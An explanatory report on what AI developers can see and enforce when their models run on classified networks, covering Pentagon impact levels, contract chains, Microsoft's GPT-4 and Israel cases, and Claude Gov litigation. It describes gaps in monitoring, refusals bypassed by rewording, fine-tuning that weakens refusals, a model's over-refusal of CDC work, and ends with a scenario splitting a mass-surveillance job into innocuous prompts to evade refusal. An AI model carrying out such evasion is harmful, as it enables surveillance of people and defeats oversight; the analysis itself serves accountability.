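# What AI developers can see and enforce when their models run on classified networks

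## How a commercial AI model reaches a classified network

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them, mostly over the internet. Each publishes a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may and may not do with the model, and customers accept it as part of their contract. Some developers also name red lines, which are uses they say they will not permit for any customer. A common example is mass domestic surveillance. Since 2024, US defense and intelligence agencies have also used commercial models on classified networks, which are government computer networks that carry secret information and admit only people with a security clearance. A developer can extend its usage policy to such a network by contract, but most of its usual enforcement tools depend on seeing what users do, and on a classified network it may see very little.

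### Enforcement on the developer's own service

When a developer runs its own service, every prompt passes through systems it controls. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this control. Enforcement starts in training, where the model learns to decline to help with harmful illegal activity and to recognize attempts to write malicious code or plan an attack. This protection is part of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so every copy of the model has it. The exception is a different version trained for a particular customer, such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security agencies.

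The next layer is a set of classifiers, separate programs that each monitor conversations in real time for one kind of violation. Anthropic builds them from Claude. If a classifier detects an attempt to produce malware, for example, the system can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer.

Some misuse only shows up in bulk. A covert influence campaign might consist of thousands of posts that look harmless one at a time, so Anthropic condenses individual exchanges into summaries and then searches the summaries for trouble at the level of the account. Staff investigate patterns of violations and can warn the customer or close the account. They do this on a large scale: Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a figure of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, with 52,000 appeals and about 1,700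 reversals. (Those bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude, so they overstate enforcement of the usage policy proper.)

All of this except the training requires the developer to receive the traffic, or at least some record of it. Developers may receive neither, even when no secrecy is involved. Many businesses use AI models through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and runs the model on its own machines. On Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), model developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run and do not receive customers' prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. However, customers can use certain models only with a setting that lets AWS keep their data and share it with the developer. AWS also runs its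 own automated abuse detection.

Similarly, when another company builds Claude into its own product, Anthropic may not be able to tell that company's users apart. Anthropic suggests that such companies send it a scrambled ID for each user, so that it can trace violations more precisely, and that they warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves. So even in ordinary commercial use, the developer sometimes relies on an intermediary to enforce its rules. Classified deployments also involve an intermediary, and they run on a network that is closed to outsiders.

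### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War in official documents since September 2025) sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the security rules, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four "impact levels", which are not numbered consecutively.

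| Impact level | Information it admits | Where the servers may be | Main route in for Pentagon users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public material and some unclassified information of low sensitivity | Any cloud, including one that the public shares | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which agencies must protect by law or policy | Any cloud with strong virtual separation between customers | NIPRNet, the unclassified military network |
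| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | A cloud for federal customers only, physically separate from other customers | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated servers in a facility approved for classified work | SIPRNet, the Secret-level military network |

DISA's guide does not cover anything above Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some details in the table may also have changed. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes a later release of the guide with new personnel rules for levels 4 to 6.

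When an announcement says the Pentagon uses a model, the levels help show whether the model runs on a classified network. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform for its staff, handles information up to level 5, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), so its 1.3 million users were not working on a classified network when they used it. The agreements with eight suppliers that the War Department announced in May 2026, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, concern levels 6 and 7.

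The step from level 5 to level 6 changes the most for a developer. DISA requires a level 6 service to be a closed, self-contained environment, including its "management plane", the controls administrators use to start, stop and reconfigure the servers. An engineer at the cloud company's ordinary offices therefore cannot change a setting over the internet. The software inside may be very familiar, since DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product.

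Microsoft offers Azure Government Secret, which is operated by cleared US citizens and connects directly to SIPRNet, according to its *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. The Pentagon's catalogue of approved services (Cyber Exchange, 2025) lists an Amazon equivalent, the AWS Secret Region, at Impact Level 6.

### From the developer to the cleared user

A commercial AI model reaches a classified network as a copy of its weights, and whoever has the copy and the hardware can run it. Anthropic's part in deploying Claude is to provide the model to the Pentagon or a main defense contractor. This fact is undisputed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The copy then runs on servers inside the government's chosen environment. It does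 not learn or change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down from outside. The company told an appeals court the same in April 2026, when it denied having any "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

Before anyone may use the model for real work, officials have to approve the system it runs on. DISA describes two steps. First, it assesses the cloud service and can grant a provisional authorization, which covers only that service, not the whole company. Then the "mission owner", the Pentagon office that wants to use the service, needs its own authorizing official to accept the remaining risk and issue an authority to operate. A finished application running on an approved cloud still needs its own authorization, so a cloud region's approval at level 6 does not automatically cover every product installed there.

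The district court found that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, partly by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.

Only the developer can train a new version of the model, but the government decides whether and when that version replaces the old one, and cloud providers must give the Pentagon 30 days' notice of any significant change to their service. If a developer discovered that its model was helping with something it should refuse, it could add a classifier to its own service the same afternoon, but on a closed network where it has no staff, it could only offer a replacement and wait for the government to install it. DISA designed its cloud approvals to protect the Pentagon's information, so a service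 could pass every security control even if its users ignored the developer's usage policy.

The next company involved is the integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger system. The best-known example is Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform that could handle information classified up to Secret. By public accounts, the article says, this made Claude the first large language model inside classified systems. Breaking Defense reports that Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven toolkit.

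An integrator's software typically gathers the relevant documents or data, sends them to the model with a prompt, and passes the answer to a person or another program. The integrator therefore knows far more than the developer about what the model is used for. It may also be able to record use or cut off a user, if its contract with the government allows it. Scientific American raises the possibility that Claude is sifting intelligence and surfacing persons of interest inside Palantir's systems while nobody at Anthropic can say where analysis ends and targeting begins. A log of prompts would help with that question but might not settle it, because prompts don't show how the model's answers are used.

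When a cleared user queries the model, the prompts and answers leave records, and DISA specifies who owns them. The Pentagon owns whatever its users enter or create in a cloud service, the logs its own offices generate, and any logs the contract requires the provider to deliver. The cloud provider keeps its operating logs, such as those for billing, capacity planning and signs of malicious activity, unless the contract specifies otherwise. It may not mine the Pentagon's data for purposes outside the contract. The Pentagon is also supposed to be able to keep the encryption keys for stored data to itself.

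A model developer that isn't also the cloud provider has no automatic right to any of these records and would have to negotiate access. The district court found that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores either.

### Air-gapped copies, staffed clouds and local devices

The route above has variants that differ in how much the developer can see. An air-gapped copy of a model has no connection to the internet or to the developer's own systems. A cloud can also be air-gapped, because it is a set of shared servers that customers use over a network, and that network can be closed. If a developer hands its weights to the operator of a closed cloud region and has no staff inside, the model is air-gapped from the developer's point of view, and the developer knows only what its customers choose to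 report.

Alternatively, the developer can place some of its own staff and software inside the classified network. OpenAI took this approach in February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers and has cleared engineers working with the government. This could restore much of the visibility and control a developer has on its commercial service, including the ability to block an answer. But the government grants the clearances and can withdraw them, and a cleared engineer who sees something troubling cannot simply describe it to uncleared colleagues or the public.

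A model can also run on a local device, such as a laptop, a vehicle or a drone ("edge" deployment). Whoever has the device then has the weights. Any logs stay on the device until someone collects them, and updates have to wait until someone installs them. Developers have the least ability to observe or interrupt a model when the device works without a network connection. OpenAI excludes edge devices from its agreement. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, and that keeping its models in the cloud therefore keeps them out of such weapons.

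### Who has a contract with whom

When a developer cannot see how its model is used or intervene, it has to rely on its contract, which may not be with the user. In a typical defense purchase, the government signs with a prime contractor, which is responsible for the whole system and signs with subcontractors for the parts. An AI developer may be one of those subcontractors, or it may license its model to a "platform partner" whose product the government buys.

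The government passes security obligations down this chain. DISA applies its requirements to prime contractors and their subcontractors, and a prime contractor may be in breach of contract if it or its subcontractor loses authorization. A developer's usage policy has to go up the chain, so the developer imposes it on the platform partner, which must hold its government customer to it. Contracts ordinarily bind only the parties that sign them. If a government officer breaks the policy, the developer may therefore have a claim against the partner rather than the government, and the partner is reluctant to confront the government because it is an important customer.

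Claude's history follows this pattern. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, says that the company began partnering with other national security contractors in 2024 and that these partnerships brought Claude into classified systems. Anthropic did not sign its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 2025. That agreement, worth up to $200 million, was for scoping possible uses and eventually designing a prototype. The Pentagon's account is similar. In a March 2026 memorandum that the district court quotes, Under Secretary Emil Michael refers to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

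The platform partners had agreed to the usage policy for Pentagon work, which the court describes as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic similarly argues in its complaint that the policy gives it no special ability to control or oversee military operations. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the government was accusing it of wanting a veto, but the technical facts support this claim.

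Direct agreements are now more common. The eight suppliers in the War Department announcement include developers such as OpenAI and Google, but also the cloud providers Microsoft, AWS and Oracle and the chipmaker NVIDIA. A cloud provider that signs may host models from developers that did not, so one cannot tell from a list of signatories who developed each model or on what terms it is supplied.

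### Four questions about any deployment

A stated red line can mean very little or quite a lot, depending on the answers to four questions.

1. Who can see how the model is used? Prompts, logs, risk scores and reports from an integrator all count, and they may be in different hands.
2. Who can stop a use? Blocking one answer, suspending one user and withdrawing the whole model are separate powers. A developer may have none of them and still be free to end its contract, though that does not by itself remove a copy of the weights from a government server.
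3. What does the contract forbid, and whom does it bind? The public usage policy is a poor guide here, because government customers often have their own version. Some contracts instead permit any lawful use.
4. Who can check? If the only people with access to the records work for the government, the public has to take the government's word that it kept to the limits. If the developer has cleared staff inside, there is a second witness, but one with a commercial stake in the answer and a legal duty to keep classified details secret.

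## Microsoft: an isolated GPT-4 for US intelligence and a service cut off in Israel

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its commercial cloud, Azure, and on separate clouds for the US government. In May 2024 it put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret government cloud with no connection to the internet. In September 2025 it cut off services that an Israeli military unit had been using on the commercial cloud, after press reports of mass surveillance. As far as outsiders can tell, Microsoft's rules against misuse were much the same on both clouds, but its chances of discovering a breach differed.

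### GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud

Microsoft announced the service on May 7, 2024, five days after it went live. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the company had spent 18 months on the project, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft put a copy of the model, with its supporting software, on a network that only the US government can reach. About 10,000 people could in theory use the service.

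Microsoft also kept the model "static", meaning that it could read files but not learn from them. A secret file that an analyst adds to a prompt affects the answer to that prompt but doesn't change the model's weights. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief in charge of the project, told Bloomberg that the aim was to stop the model from learning from people's questions and then somehow revealing what it had learned. Otherwise, with thousands of users, a detail from one analyst's question might appear in an answer to someone not authorized to see it.

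Chappell qualified this in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), saying that customers could add their own data and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose). Microsoft supplied a static model, but an agency could train its own version on secret material. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the original GPT-4's behavior is only a rough guide to what an agency's version would refuse to do.

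OpenAI could not see the prompts. In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), a blog post about the service's later security approval, Microsoft promises that prompts and answers stay inside the top-secret cloud, that neither OpenAI nor other customers can get them, and that Microsoft won't use them to improve its products. The company did not rule out access by its own staff inside that cloud, or say whether its automated abuse monitoring runs there. It is therefore unknown how much Microsoft can see, and OpenAI would have had to rely on whatever Microsoft or the government chose to pass on.

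The applicable usage policy was probably Microsoft's. Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) says the company's terms bind all its customers. These terms include an Acceptable Use Policy and an AI Code of Conduct, which require human oversight and prohibit using the services to harm people. But an intelligence agency may have negotiated exceptions, as some of Anthropic's government customers did.

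A few months earlier, in January, The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI had dropped the ban on military use from its policy. One expert it interviewed thought the new wording avoided the question of warfighting by concentrating on weapons. It isn't clear that OpenAI's policy applied to Azure customers, because they buy from Microsoft. OpenAI's direct agreement with the Pentagon in 2026 leaves a similar uncertainty. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but an agency that uses an OpenAI model through Azure is arguably using Microsoft's service.

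### Which model was first

Anthropic also says it was first. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its CEO, Amodei (2026), calls it the "first frontier AI company to deploy our models" on classified networks. The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* dated the company's support for the military to June 2024. That date probably refers to Anthropic's announcement that two Claude 3 models were available through AWS's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft's GPT-4 service had gone live in early May 2024.

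Amodei's sentence may still be true because of the words "our models". Microsoft had deployed a model developed by OpenAI, which did not announce a classified deployment of its own until February 2026. The distinction is thin, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, had supplied a model for someone else to host. Fortune (2026) pointed out in April that Claude's place on classified networks depended on Palantir and AWS, which ran the software platforms and the cloud.

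Microsoft's claim was also narrow. The company said only that no *major* large language model had run fully separated from the internet before. A year earlier, the data company Scale AI had announced the first large language model on a classified network, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. Scale AI advertised that its platform, Donovan, would use human feedback to fine-tune the technology continuously rather than keep the model static.

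The order changes again if "first" means first approved for real work. When Microsoft announced its service, the intelligence agencies had not yet tested or accredited it. It was approved in January 2025, by which time it offered a newer model, GPT-4o. Claude had reached Palantir's Secret-level platform in late 2024. *Scientific American* describes this as making Claude the first large language model inside classified systems, which can be right only if "first" is defined in some such way.

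In early 2026 some news reports went further and described Claude as the only such model. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called it the only one available in the military's classified systems, and Fortune (2026) wrote in March that until recently no other model had been authorized for classified settings. Taken literally, these claims were wrong. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) announced that the Pentagon had approved the service for Secret-level work in February 2025. Microsoft also announced that GPT-5.2 was available for Secret and Top Secret government work five weeks before the Axios article, in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026).

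The reports may have been describing practical dependence. Approving a cloud service doesn't put a model into any particular military application, so officials might have had no substitute ready in the tools they relied on. The Fortune article quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael recalling Pentagon leaders' alarm at depending so heavily on one provider "without another alternative". But Phillips lists Palantir among the early adopters of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's classified clouds, which weakens this explanation.

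### The services Microsoft disabled in Israel

The Israeli case took place on a commercial cloud, not a classified US network. Microsoft says it has a standard commercial relationship with Israel's Ministry of Defense and supplies it with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

Microsoft reviewed its relationship with the ministry twice. The first time, after employees and journalists raised concerns about the war in Gaza, it interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence of a breach, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supported.

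On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use*, identify it as Unit 8200, which has a role similar to the NSA's. Its officers could collect, play back and analyze millions of calls a day. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and on August 15 the company announced a second review, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling.

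Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the results to employees in a memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and the cloud storage and AI services attached to them. Smith did not name the unit or list the products. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

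Microsoft's reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because the company treats customer content as off limits in this kind of investigation. They used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records can show that a customer is storing a lot of data in one country and paying for AI services, but they may not show that the data are phone calls. Smith thanked the *Guardian* because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

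Microsoft also gave the ministry's representatives an opportunity to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. So Microsoft could suspend a service on strong indications, without proof of what was in the files, and leave the customer to explain.

It is much less certain that the cut-off stopped any surveillance. GeekWire, citing the *Guardian*, reported that the data left Azure in early August, weeks before Smith's memo, and that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. The Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent the work from shifting to them. In the same AP story, carried by SecurityWeek, an Israeli security official said the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. The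 official had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but the early transfer of the data makes the statement plausible.

### What an air gap would have removed

Both reviews drew on internal documents, but only the second found a problem. The main reason seems to be that Microsoft by then had a specific allegation to test, about a particular unit and kind of data. The allegation came from people outside the company who talked to reporters. On a top-secret US network, fewer people know what a model is used for, and they risk prosecution if they disclose it. Leaks still happen, as they did with Unit 8200's secret work, but a company can't base its enforcement on them.

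The business records would also be harder to use on a classified network. Microsoft might still notice a sudden jump in storage from its billing and capacity records, but it would probably need cleared investigators to find out why, and it could not publish their findings without the government's consent. OpenAI, whose model runs on Microsoft's cloud, would not even have the billing records unless Microsoft shared them.

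In the Israeli case, Microsoft controlled the subscriptions and could disable them itself. On an isolated cloud, Microsoft's cleared operators might be able to suspend a service, but they would be working on the customer's network and under the customer's security rules. OpenAI would have no way to suspend the service itself.

Employees are another possible source of information, but they were unreliable even on the commercial cloud. Davies and Abraham report that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff at the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Sources told them that the inquiry had examined conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. An isolated government cloud depends even more on a small group of cleared staff, who often come from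 the agencies they serve and may be legally barred from telling headquarters what they see.

### Changes to Microsoft's review process

Outside pressure on Microsoft continued after the cut-off. In December 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human rights checks work, as The National (2026) reported. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and three other organizations in asking Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left around the same time.

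Microsoft published its five-page summary on June 4, 2026. Covington had finished its work, and the factual findings were the same as in September. When it announced the second review, Microsoft had promised to share the findings with the public, but the summary adds little evidence that an outsider could check. Most of the new material is about changes in five areas:

- a stronger review of national security work before Microsoft signs a contract
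- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, to take account of new information such as a change in a project's scope
- more guidance for employees on what the rules mean and when to raise a question
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish

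None of these measures lets Microsoft see customer content, so once a contract is signed, Microsoft will still depend on business records and on people speaking up. The pre-contract review is the most relevant to an air-gapped system because it happens while Microsoft can still ask questions and refuse the work. The clearance reform does not extend to the United States, where Microsoft runs its top-secret cloud.

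In December 2026, Microsoft faced a new privacy complaint in the Netherlands. According to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), two advocacy groups say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

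## Claude Gov: what Anthropic could and could not see

It is still unclear how much Microsoft's staff can see on its top-secret cloud. Far more is public about Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security agencies, because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. In a supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaves, during a military operation. To show that it couldn't, Anthropic had to explain what it can see and do after it hands over a model.

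Most of the detail comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The US District Court for the Northern District of California drew on it heavily in August 2026 when it set out the undisputed facts.

### From Amazon's marketplace to a separate model

Anthropic says it began preparing for government work in 2023. US intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in 2024, through Amazon and Palantir. That year Anthropic also worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, which it says no other leading AI company had done.

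The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic first told the public about it three months later, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). By then, agencies at the highest level of national security were using the models, and Anthropic limited access to people who work in classified environments.

In June 2025 Claude received authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified work. In July the Pentagon signed its direct agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, and gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. In August Anthropic made a deal with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. The district court described this as an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of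 government, which is hard to reconcile with a model reserved for classified environments. The court may have confused Claude Gov with Claude for Government, which its ruling mentions elsewhere.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. This clearance lets a company support classified projects, but it doesn't give the company's staff access to any particular system. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare were in force throughout the vetting, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem at the time.

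### Why ordinary Claude was a poor fit

A commercial model has some reason to refuse to work with a page marked "Secret", because most people who paste such a page into a chatbot should not have it. Cleared analysts handle these pages as a normal part of their job, so Anthropic made Claude Gov less likely to refuse requests that involve classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic also used feedback from the agencies to improve the model's command of important languages and its analysis of cybersecurity data.

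The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. The district court did not describe the prompts. They may have concerned dangerous pathogens, since an epidemiologist and someone planning an attack can ask much the same question about how a disease spreads. Once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

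In the lawsuit, the government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the incident. The court gave it little weight because it found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that the agency disliked Anthropic's fix. The CDC also wasn't using Claude Gov, so the incident is poor evidence of how the military's model behaves. It does show that a developer's safeguards can interfere with legitimate work, and that the developer can't fix the problem until someone reports it. On a classified network, a refusal might go unreported for a long time, or the user might switch to another tool.

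Anthropic says Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. That may well be true, but a model trained to refuse less should score differently on some of the tests.

### Alignment training

The district court described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: training, live monitoring and the usage policy. Of these, only training can stop anything by itself on Claude Gov.

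Anthropic uses alignment training to try to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. This training rewards some kinds of answers and discourages others, over many examples. Every copy of the model has the resulting tendencies, including one on a closed network.

This protection is imperfect even on the commercial service. A model's output is partly random, and Anthropic acknowledges in its complaint that the same prompt can produce different responses. A user who gets a refusal can reword the request or try again. Anthropic might notice if a commercial customer did that forty times in an afternoon, but it could not notice if a Claude Gov user did.

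Anthropic has said more about the refusals it relaxed than about those it kept. Anthropic says in its complaint that it neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but that doesn't mean it trained Claude to refuse. A model with no special training for a task may attempt it anyway and do it badly, which is one of the dangers Anthropic cites as a reason for the ban.

### The risk monitor

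Unlike the classifiers on the commercial service, the monitor that records Claude Gov's risk scores can't change or block an answer. Anthropic also can't read the scores.

The court did not identify who can read the scores. The most likely readers are the agency that uses the model and the company that operates the platform. With the scores, an inspector at either one could read the hundred riskiest prompts of the month instead of sampling from a million. But someone would have to decide to look, and the court named no one in its findings who has a duty to do so.

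It is also unclear which risks the monitor scores. If Anthropic designed it mainly to spot requests about biological weapons, for example, a prompt about an American's travel history would probably get a low score. Even if the monitor scored each prompt accurately, it could miss a use that is objectionable mainly because of its scale.

### What the military's usage policy allowed

Anthropic says it has never offered a model without a usage policy. But from early on, it wrote what it called "contractual exceptions" for selected government agencies, and the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners accepted was considerably looser than the public one. The table compares the two policies, using the district court's findings and Anthropic's complaint.

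| Use | General policy | Military policy as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Offensive cyber operations | Forbids exploiting cyber vulnerabilities | Permitted |
| Collecting intelligence | Forbids surveillance of people without their consent | Permitted in certain forms |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden |
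| Lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden without human oversight | Forbidden |

The last two rows became the subject of the dispute with the Pentagon. The third and fourth rows are difficult to apply together. Foreign intelligence often includes messages between people abroad and people in the United States, so an analyst might begin with a permitted search and end up with a forbidden one in the same database. The word "mass" is also imprecise. Fifty Americans is presumably too few and five million is clearly enough, but a contractor judging a case in between would need more guidance.

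A breach can also happen without the user intending it. In the negotiations, Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user wanted. This is a particular danger when the model works as an agent, choosing and carrying out a series of steps with little supervision. For instance, an analyst could ask it to trace a foreign smuggler's contacts, and the model might follow each contact to several more until it had compiled files on thousands of people in the United States.

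The court called this a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it, and says in its appeal that it has never tried to use the policy to control the Pentagon or any other customer.

### A copy that stays as delivered

Michael's memorandum also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The district court accepted that a deployed Claude model is static, like Microsoft's copy of GPT-4. Using the model doesn't change its weights, so it can't drift in the way Michael described.

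Engineers sometimes use "drift" for a different problem, when a fixed model becomes less accurate because its training data is out of date. Claude Gov could have this problem. That would be a reason to install a newer model, but it would not give Anthropic any control over the old one.

Changing a language model's tendency to refuse a certain kind of request normally takes more training, because that tendency is spread across a huge number of weights. The training produces a new set of weights, so Anthropic replaces the old model completely. Conventional software is easier to correct. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, a programmer can find the faulty lines and send every customer a small patch.

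An integrator can usually change the standing instructions that accompany each prompt, the documents the model receives and the tools it can use, all without changing the weights. Any of these changes can make the model behave quite differently. For example, an integrator could give a model previously used only to summarize reports the ability to search a database of phone records, and Anthropic might never find out.

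### Who tests each version

The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision. By August 2026, according to the district court, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might quietly alter a model's behavior before delivery. Government testers could detect a crude change, such as a new refusal to discuss missiles. They would be less likely to detect a flaw that appeared only under rare conditions, because they can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" systems. The court noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why its own testing would be inadequate.

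The tests give little assurance that Anthropic's red lines will hold, because their purpose is to find out whether the model works for the government. A tester who saw Claude refuse to compile files on Americans might conclude that it had behaved correctly, or might report the refusal as a defect. If the tester reported it, Anthropic would hear about the refusal and could decide whether to change the model. Testing is therefore one of the few points at which the company could learn something about intended uses, since after deployment it has to wait for its customers to tell it.

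### "No back door or remote kill switch"

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which was hearing a parallel challenge, asked both sides to explain how Claude operates after deployment. Anthropic answered on April 22, 2026, in a 96-page filing (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model. According to the brief, Anthropic also can't send the model a change that the Pentagon hasn't approved, and it can't operate or access classifiers, "probes" (tools that read a model's internal activity for warning signs) or any other monitoring that runs alongside the model.

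Prompts and answers pass between the user and a server inside the closed network. Anthropic would see them only if someone built a channel to copy them out, and a security officer would have good reason to object to that, since the prompts may contain secrets.

Anthropic keeps some influence. It decides how to train the next version and whether to supply it, and the Pentagon may want help using the current one. Some of its engineers also have clearances. In a later declaration, Michael listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, and cited possible access by cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give them such access, and that they would work under its direction and oversight.

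That is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it makes it harder to claim that Anthropic sees nothing. An engineer who helps an agency fix a problem might well see some of its prompts, even if secrecy rules barred the engineer from telling the rest of the company about them.

Every gap in Anthropic's access helped its legal defense, so it had an interest in describing itself as powerless. A company trying to reassure the public about its red lines would have an incentive to emphasize its control, because people have less reason to trust a ban that the company can't monitor.

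Even so, the account is probably accurate in its main points. The government helps run these systems, so it had both the access and a strong motive to produce evidence of a hidden connection. The district court found Anthropic's evidence on this point "unrebutted". That finding applies only to the California case, because Michael's later declaration contested the evidence in Washington. But the parts of his argument that Anthropic's brief addresses concern what the company might do before delivery or with the Pentagon's permission, and neither amounts to a kill switch. The Washington court upheld a separate risk designation in September 2026, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

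The lack of visibility also limits what Anthropic can say about compliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He would know of one only if a customer or partner had complained. For the same reason, if Anthropic knows of no policy breach on a classified network, that is very weak evidence that none has occurred.

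### One forbidden request, layer by layer

Suppose an analyst at a defense agency wants to profile 50,000 people in an American city and rank them by how likely they are to join a protest. The agency has bought phone-location records and collected public social media posts. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would clearly cover this use.

The analyst would probably work in an integrator's software, which retrieves the records and sends them to Claude Gov. If the analyst described the whole project in a single prompt, the model might refuse, though public sources don't show whether it would. A refusal would appear on the analyst's screen, but the system would not alert Anthropic.

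Splitting the job into many prompts is more practical and harder to catch. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software might send 50,000 separate prompts, each with one person's records and a request for a summary and a score from 1 to 10. Each prompt would look much like ordinary threat analysis, which Anthropic deliberately made Claude Gov less likely to refuse. The prompt might not reveal that the person was American, or that 49,999 others were in the queue.

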